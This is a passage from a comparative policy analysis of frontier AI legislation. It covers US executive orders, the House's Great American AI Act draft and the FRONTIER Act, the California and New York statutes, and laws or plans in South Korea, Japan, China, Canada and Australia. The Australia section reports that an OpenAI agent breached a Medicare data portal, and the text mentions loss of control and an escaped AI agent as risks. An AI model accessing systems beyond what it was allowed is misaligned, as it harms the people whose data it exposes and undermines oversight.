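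The same letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, including their compute use and test results. This request is harder for the Commission to meet, because its right to inspect a model is of limited use when nobody has declared the training run.

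## What has the United States enacted, and what has it only proposed?

Most of the leading frontier developers are based in the United States, but Congress has not passed a law on the safety of their models. The legal duties specific to frontier developers come from state laws, beginning with California's. Federal action so far consists of presidential orders, voluntary agreements and bills. Much of the debate in Washington is about whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

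### Presidential orders and voluntary promises

Joe Biden created the first federal duty for frontier developers in October 2023, with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report this to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the model's weights and the results of their adversarial tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

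In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, but California, New York and both of the main House proposals use the same compute threshold.

Some Republicans then added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The opponents included state lawmakers, state attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so senators who voted to remove it could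 still support a narrower bill that included such rules.

Trump kept trying to override state AI laws. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the part of a federal broadband fund not needed for building networks.

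Neither measure cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and there is no federal frontier AI statute. The threat to broadband money might lead a legislature to drop even a lawful bill to protect its funding.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The framework was a set of recommendations, so it changed nobody's legal duties.

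*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the shift in the administration's position on safety to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks and concentrated on preempting state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days of access to a model before its release, Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Developers can refuse, as they can with Britain's AI Security Institute.

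The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise might face a claim under existing law that it had misled customers or investors. Five days after signing the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

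The accord still matters to the debate over legislation, because companies that have publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to oppose a law that requires them. They can reasonably object to particular auditors, deadlines or penalties.

### Two House texts that are easy to confuse

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have produced two federal proposals. On 4 June they released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that covers workforce training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July,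 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Sponsors introduced the rules for frontier developers on 23 July as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), differs from the June draft in several important ways.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, including later training | Same |
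| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million a year; heavier duties above $500 million | Any developer of a covered model; heavier duties in two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
| Outside checks | A licensed organisation every six months, for large developers | A yearly compliance audit for large developers; a licensed organisation as well for very large ones |
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
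| Report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Same |
| Federal power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
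| Length of preemption | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |

The three-year freeze on state laws is in the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act. Press and legal accounts have confused the two. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July. The mistake is understandable because the bill's sponsors developed it as part of the wider package, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026).

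The June draft would displace more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but only for three years. Its federal transparency duties would expire at the same time, and states could then legislate again unless Congress renewed the provisions. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws until Congress changed the law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The lowest tier includes anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. These developers would publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They would also report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model.

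Under the bill, a developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the audit's findings. Large developers would also register with the Commerce Department, but officials could not reject a complete and accurate registration, so this is not a licensing scheme.

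The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Developers in this tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence. Besides checking whether a developer followed its own framework, as an ordinary auditor does, the organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder.

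The FRONTIER Act sets out how each assessment would work:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends the government and the developer a report with any corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the organisation what it has done or will do about them.
3. The organisation has another seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

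If the organisation concludes at any time that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

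Both definitions will cause difficulties. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model helps to start an epidemic, so an organisation that weighs this against faster drug discovery will be comparing two rough guesses. A sufficiently useful model could also pass despite a risk that many people would find unacceptable. The single-incident rule leaves out harms that build up slowly. Thirty separate attacks that each cost a hospital $50 million would add up to $1.5 billion, but none would meet the threshold.

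The verification organisation's recommendations are not clearly binding either. Section 5 of the bill penalises a developer that fails to respond to them, but does not directly penalise one that responds by refusing to follow them. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could largely determine how binding the recommendations are. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

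The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come without warning if there was no time to give one. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

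An American developer could receive an emergency order because its model was too dangerous, even if it had complied with every rule. The European Commission's interim measures, by contrast, depend on a breach of the law.

The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It might well not bind a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

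The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders, but it leaves the decision with a Secretary whom the president can dismiss, so an administration that opposed intervention could leave the power unused.

### How much state law would survive?

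Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out developers.

The sponsors intended the clause to cover laws that states have already passed, despite the word "new". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them. A court would probably read it as the sponsors do, but a state could argue that the word "new" protects its existing law.

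The clause covers more developers than the bill's own duties do. Those duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from pure deployers. A state therefore could not require safety disclosures about a dangerous biological model that used much less computing power, even though the federal act would not require them either. The sponsors may have meant to prevent states from regulating just below the federal threshold, but filling the resulting gap would take a new act of Congress.

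State attorneys general would keep some role. They could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and they could sue developers that broke the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

The June draft would instead preempt laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and preserve state authority over what happens at or after a model's release (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Saxena reports that Trahan's office acknowledged this would reach beyond safety. The draft would displace AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, which covers watermarks on AI-generated content.

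Responses to the draft focused mainly on preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its co-chairs said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also criticised the clause. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

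On 19 November, two weeks after the elections, Trahan announced a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the ban in Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that Trahan had not released the full text.

If a state required yearly audits of every frontier developer, including those too small for the federal audit rule, Section 9(b) as introduced would block the law, while floor preemption would probably allow it. Many cases would be less clear. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal act but impose weaker penalties. Someone, most likely a court, would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Such cases will depend heavily on the wording of the new clause, so a summary of it cannot settle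 them.

The change also weakens the bargain behind the bill, because companies and Republicans who accepted federal audits in return for one set of rules would now get the audits along with any stricter rules the states kept. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

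### What the new Congress can change

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. AI was an unusually prominent issue. In one exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings. They can summon company executives, demand documents and question officials about the accord or the voluntary reviews. None of this needs Trump's signature. The most certain effect on legislation is that a law displacing state rules cannot pass without votes from Democrats, many of whom opposed the June draft over that point.

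Passing a law of their own is much harder for Democrats. They are four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, overriding a veto by Trump would still take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also cannot repeal Executive Order 14365 by themselves or order the Justice Department to drop a lawsuit against a state.

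Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so he is unlikely to sign a strict bill. But he has asked developers for early access to their models and signed an accord that includes outside audits. He might accept a bill that turned some of those promises into law, particularly if it gave him part of the national standard he wants or was attached to one he could not easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Floor preemption makes it harder to offer him part of that standard.

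Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will join the House in January and wants federal safety rules with independent checks.

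All of these sponsors have until 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, to pass their bills. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If that does not happen, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Trahan's party will be in charge.

### The state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Wiener's SB 1047, in September 2024 after an intense fight. The bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the most disputed duties and focused on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

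New York's RAISE Act also became milder on the way to becoming law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended text follows SB 53 much more closely.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
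|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Same thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
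| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |

Illinois legislators passed the third law in this group, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared in Congress. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York statutes. California and New York have no audit requirements for the federal ban to displace, so Trahan and Obernolte probably had Illinois in mind, or laws that other states might pass later.

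Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern the people who check AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The FRONTIER Act also relies on approved private bodies, but it makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and shields the assessors, rather than developers, from most lawsuits. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and letting the public report misconduct by auditors. Such rules matter more when a law makes audits compulsory and companies can choose their auditors.

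Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires approval before release, and neither gives the state a power like the federal emergency order. A developer could therefore publish an honest report on a dangerous model and still lawfully release the model. The laws do make safety frameworks enforceable. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it can now face a penalty from California's attorney general.

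### Utah and the White House letter

The federal government can also influence state legislation without preempting it. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah legislature, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting public safety and children, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February the White House wrote to the state's legislative leaders to oppose the bill, describing it as unfixable. The legislature ended its session in March without passing the bill.

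No federal law prevented Utah's legislators from passing HB 286, and the Justice Department would then have needed a court to block it. But Republicans controlled the legislature and had reasons not to defy a Republican president, who had threatened broadband funding two months earlier. Bills fail for many reasons, particularly in a short session, so the letter may not have been decisive. Still, it suggests that the Senate's rejection of the moratorium did not leave states free from federal pressure.

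This kind of pressure probably works less well in states that Democrats control. Newsom and Hochul both signed their laws while Trump was president, Hochul within days of Executive Order 14365. In the November elections, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### One national standard or many state laws?

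Supporters of a single standard argue that developers cannot sensibly follow different rules in every state. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports both House texts, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the country behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A good argument for a single standard is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state's rule about training effectively applies to the whole country, including people who had no vote on it.

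The industry's best-known estimate is that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster without state laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that this part depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

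The estimate is also about state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only California's of the three frontier statutes could have been among them, because he published the analysis in November and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the next month. Many state laws may burden a company that sells hiring software in every state, but we can infer very little from that about what it would cost a handful of developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

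Those developers still face a fairly small patchwork of state laws. California and New York use the same thresholds and much of the same language, so one framework could probably satisfy both. The reporting deadlines differ, but a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will easily meet California's 15-day one. SB 53 also lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. The burden could grow if twenty states passed laws with conflicting definitions. That risk is a reason to set a national standard eventually, but it is weak evidence that developers need relief from these statutes now.

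A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government is better equipped than the states. It has intelligence agencies, classified information about foreign threats, and specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. A state emergency office that receives a report about an escaped AI agent has little of this. Only a national authority could credibly order a developer to suspend a model everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would create that power whether or not it displaced any state laws.

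One argument for state laws is that they impose the only binding duties on frontier AI. Congress has debated AI for years without passing frontier safety rules, so preemption without a federal replacement would leave none in place. Supporters can also point to public opinion. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the question was not about which level of government should act, and people who want more regulation might well prefer federal rules.

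Much of the material in the federal bills also came from the states. DLA Piper traces the June draft's frontier provisions to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act then moved from California's 15-day deadline to New York's 72 hours, which would have been harder if only one state had legislated. Section 9(b) as introduced would have stopped states from trying different rules in the areas where the technology is changing fastest and nobody yet knows which rules work.

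The industry's arguments do not always persuade state politicians. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though CCIA had opposed it at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked him in May to veto it, saying it would create "a fragmented regulatory environment".

Floor preemption would keep the main benefits of both approaches, since every developer would have the same minimum duties and states could still add to them. It would do little for companies that think states add too much. States would have strong reason to keep legislating if the federal minimum were weak. They would have less reason if Congress passed strict audits and a working emergency power, and most of the patchwork of state laws might then never appear.

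## Which other governments kept, changed or dropped their promises, and why?

South Korea, Japan, China, Canada and Australia had all announced plans for AI legislation by the end of 2024. South Korea has since brought into force a broad law that includes safety duties for frontier models, and Japan has passed a law without penalties. China has put off its general AI law and regulates particular kinds of service instead. Canada's bill died when a parliamentary session ended, and the government doesn't plan to bring it back. Australia dropped its plan in December 2025, then promised new duties for frontier developers less than a year later.

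### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly took two attempts to pass an AI law. A first bill got through a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The act promotes the AI industry, with support for research, startups and data centres, and regulates some AI systems (Cho, *Could you be fined for AI content?*, 2026).

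The regulatory part covers three subjects, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*: fully automated systems in critical fields such as energy and finance, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, the act's version of the frontier category. A government decree sets the threshold for this category at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same figure as in California, and adds conditions on how advanced a model is and how much harm it could do. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents.

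When the act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. The extra conditions make it hard for outsiders to check that judgement, and it will become harder to defend as training runs grow. The EU and California already had frontier duties in force, so Korea's were a first only among individual countries, though officials described them as a world first.

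Enforcement is mild even where the act applies. The ministry in charge can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. New York's maximum for a first violation is about fifty times as high. The ministry will not investigate companies or impose sanctions during the act's first year, which ends in late January 2027, and it may extend this grace period.

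Most of the complaints have come from companies far from the frontier. South Korea's Startup Alliance surveyed 101 local AI startups and found that 98% had no system for complying with the act (Mok, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, 2026). The ministry has 30 days, extendable by another 30, to confirm whether a service counts as "high-impact", which could delay a startup's launch by two months. Ten months after the act took effect, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at one of Seoul's large firms, argued that it was still unclear who owed which duties (김, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). Kang also saw a gap in how the law assigns responsibility and compensates victims when an AI agent acting on its own causes an accident.

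South Korea kept its promise, but on the government's own reading the frontier duties applied to nobody on the day they began.

### Japan

In February 2024 a working group of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline for stricter rules than the government later chose. The government would have designated developers of the most advanced models, and these developers would have had to test their models and report on their compliance, or face penalties. The proposal came from within the party, so the government broke no formal promise when it took a different approach.

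Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act creates an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give the companies advice or guidance, but the act contains no fines. It doesn't single out frontier models, so their developers have the same general duty to cooperate as other AI businesses.

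The case for this approach is that existing laws already punish many misuses of AI, and that Japan had a more pressing problem: its people and companies used AI less than those in other rich countries. Ministry advice can also strongly influence a company that deals with the same officials every year, but it is much less likely to sway a developer that has little business in Japan and disagrees with the advice.

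### China

In June 2023, China's central government, the State Council, announced that it was preparing a draft AI Law for the national legislature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. The 2024 plan listed the draft again. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), Akin Gump took this to mean that the legislature would receive the draft that year. The Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan, quoted by Geopolitechs, describes the listing more cautiously as a "preparatory item". The 2025 plan left out the draft law and promised only to advance legislation for the sound development of AI.

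The State Council strengthened its language again in May 2026, when it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation". Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*, reported this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up such a law. In one respect the promise was weaker than that of 2023, because it did not name a specific draft. None of the 14 draft laws that the State Council planned to submit in 2026 is about AI, according to the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). "Comprehensive legislation" could also mean several statutes rather than one. The legislature's own annual report had promised only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*.

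On 3 November an official of China's economic planning agency said again that the country would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI law. The legislature's Standing Committee did not adopt one three days later, when it passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported.

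Chinese developers nevertheless have more binding rules to follow than British developers do. Regulators have issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated images and generative AI, and the revised Cybersecurity Law has contained AI provisions since 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and companionship. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba decided to switch off customised humanlike agents before the rules took effect.

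None of these rules uses a compute threshold. They apply to frontier models when a company offers them to the Chinese public. Before launching a generative service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this is closer to prior approval than anything in the EU or California. But the assessment is largely about the service's output, particularly on politics. The generative AI rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

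This system probably makes a general law less urgent. The Cyberspace Administration, which wrote most of the rules, can issue a new measure when a new product appears, without waiting for the legislature.

### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, before any of the other four governments had introduced a bill. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the minister proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems.

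The bill never got out of committee in the House of Commons. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and caused every unfinished government bill to lapse. Lack of time only partly explains the bill's failure. Parliament had it for two and a half years, and the EU's AI Act took just under three from the Commission's proposal to the European Parliament's final vote.

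Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who soon said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. The national strategy that followed on 4 June 2026, *AI for All*, contains no general AI law. Mondaq's *A Framework Without A Rulebook* considers a revival of AIDA unlikely, and Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* expects a gradual mix of privacy reform, online safety, standards and sector-specific rules.

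The government introduced two of those pieces within days. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", for example by having procedures for conversations about suicide or violence. Bill C-36, the third attempt at privacy reform, would make organisations explain significant automated decisions, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offences, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). A new regulator would enforce both, but officials expected setting it up to take 18 months, as CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) reported. Neither bill is designed to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

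Ministers' statements about frontier models have been vague. Solomon made two in 2026 that proposed neither a duty nor a date. In September he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). In November he expressed concern about the frontier of AI and called Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

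The government has been much more specific about money. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) describes a budget that includes C$150 million for LawZero, a Montréal group that works on safe AI, and an equity stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the developer Cohere. A government that owns part of an AI developer has a financial reason to be careful about regulating one, although there is no evidence that this has influenced Canadian policy.

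### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, a definition of "high risk" and several ways to enforce the rules (Gradient Institute, *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*). The proposed definition included the most capable general-purpose models, so frontier developers would have had to comply.

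The following August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against the guardrails. It preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology, because it feared that new ones would discourage innovation. The government took the same approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Existing regulators stayed in charge of AI in their own fields, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Keep Australians safe*. The government also created an AI Safety Institute to advise them, with A$30 million in funding but no statutory powers.

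Experts disagreed about the decision. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared it to regulating drones with road rules, because agents carry out tasks that existing laws did not anticipate. The law professor Niloufer Selvadurai thought it sensible to look for specific gaps in the law first, because AI has such varied uses. Both have a point, but Johnson's is stronger for frontier models, because no Australian regulator was responsible for them and so nobody was well placed to find the gaps.

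Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, changed direction in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he joined Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, in promising Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI would draft them, and ministers expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age. The announcement concentrated on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creators, but it was a clear reversal because the standards would be mandatory. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concluded that the government now thought AI needed its own regulation. According to Maddocks, Charlton had also begun to separate everyday harms from frontier risks such as poorly supervised autonomous systems.

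Australians learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Albanese had already decided in July to regulate, so the breach did not reopen that question, but it visibly affected what he planned to regulate. On 10 November ministers promised that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure, allow independent evaluation and disclose incidents quickly. They also proposed a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* traces that proposal to the investigation of the breach.

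The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm they could have taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ministers have therefore committed to considering the offence, but they could still decide against it.

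A parliamentary committee then made 46 more detailed recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). One was to give evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee suggested that developers training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of national safety institutes. None of this was law by early December 2026. Australia's pledge is still unusually complete when judged by the same questions as a British one. It applies to frontier developers, sets out their duties, proposes an enforcer and gives an approximate date. Its main omission is a definition of which companies count as frontier developers.

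### Eight promises compared

| | What the government promised | What happened | Binding duties specific to frontier models, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A general AI law | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Yes, but the government believed in January that no model qualified, and the grace period on fines still applies |
| Japan | A general AI law | Passed in May 2025 without penalties | None |
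| China | A draft AI Law (2023) | Off the plan in 2025; "comprehensive legislation" promised in 2026 without a named draft | None, though rules for public services also apply to frontier models |
| Canada | AIDA (introduced in 2022) | Lapsed in January 2025; no plan to revive it | None |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails (proposed in 2024) | Dropped in December 2025; frontier duties promised in November 2026 | None yet |
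| United Kingdom | Binding rules for the most powerful models (2024) | No bill | None |
| European Union | AI legislation within 100 days (2019) | Proposed in 2021 and passed in 2024, with frontier duties added on the way | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |
| United States | One federal standard (2025) | Bills in Congress; several states passed their own laws | None at federal level; California's apply now and New York's from January 2027 |

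Eight cases are too few to measure how much any single factor matters. Five explanations, each present or absent, give 32 possible combinations, and several of the cases are unfinished. The cases also aren't independent, because governments copy one another and deal with many of the same American companies. Eight cases can still disprove a general rule, since one clear counterexample is enough.

### Control of the legislature and the breadth of the bill

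Control of the legislature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to deliver an AI law. Britain's government had a large majority and produced no bill. China's leaders face no real opposition in the legislature, but there was still no general AI law more than three years after they first announced one. Japan's government passed its act without a majority in the lower house. South Korea's act passed in an Assembly that the opposition controlled, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law.

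The Japanese and South Korean laws required little of companies, which made it easier for rival parties to agree. Control of the legislature probably matters more for a strict law. Australia's government, which has no majority in the Senate, needed the Greens' votes in November 2026 for a separate online safety bill that also covers AI chatbots. According to WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*, the Greens' conditions included raising the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. A government without a majority may therefore end up with a stricter law than it proposed.

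The number of subjects a bill covers seems to matter less than what those subjects are and who objects to them. Breadth could explain the failures, since Canada tied AIDA to privacy reform, British ministers added copyright to a short bill on testing, and the law China still lacks is a comprehensive one. But the EU, South Korea and Japan all passed broad laws. Breadth may even have helped in South Korea and Japan, because their acts combined regulation with support for industry, which gave companies a reason to want them. Adding copyright hurt the British bill.

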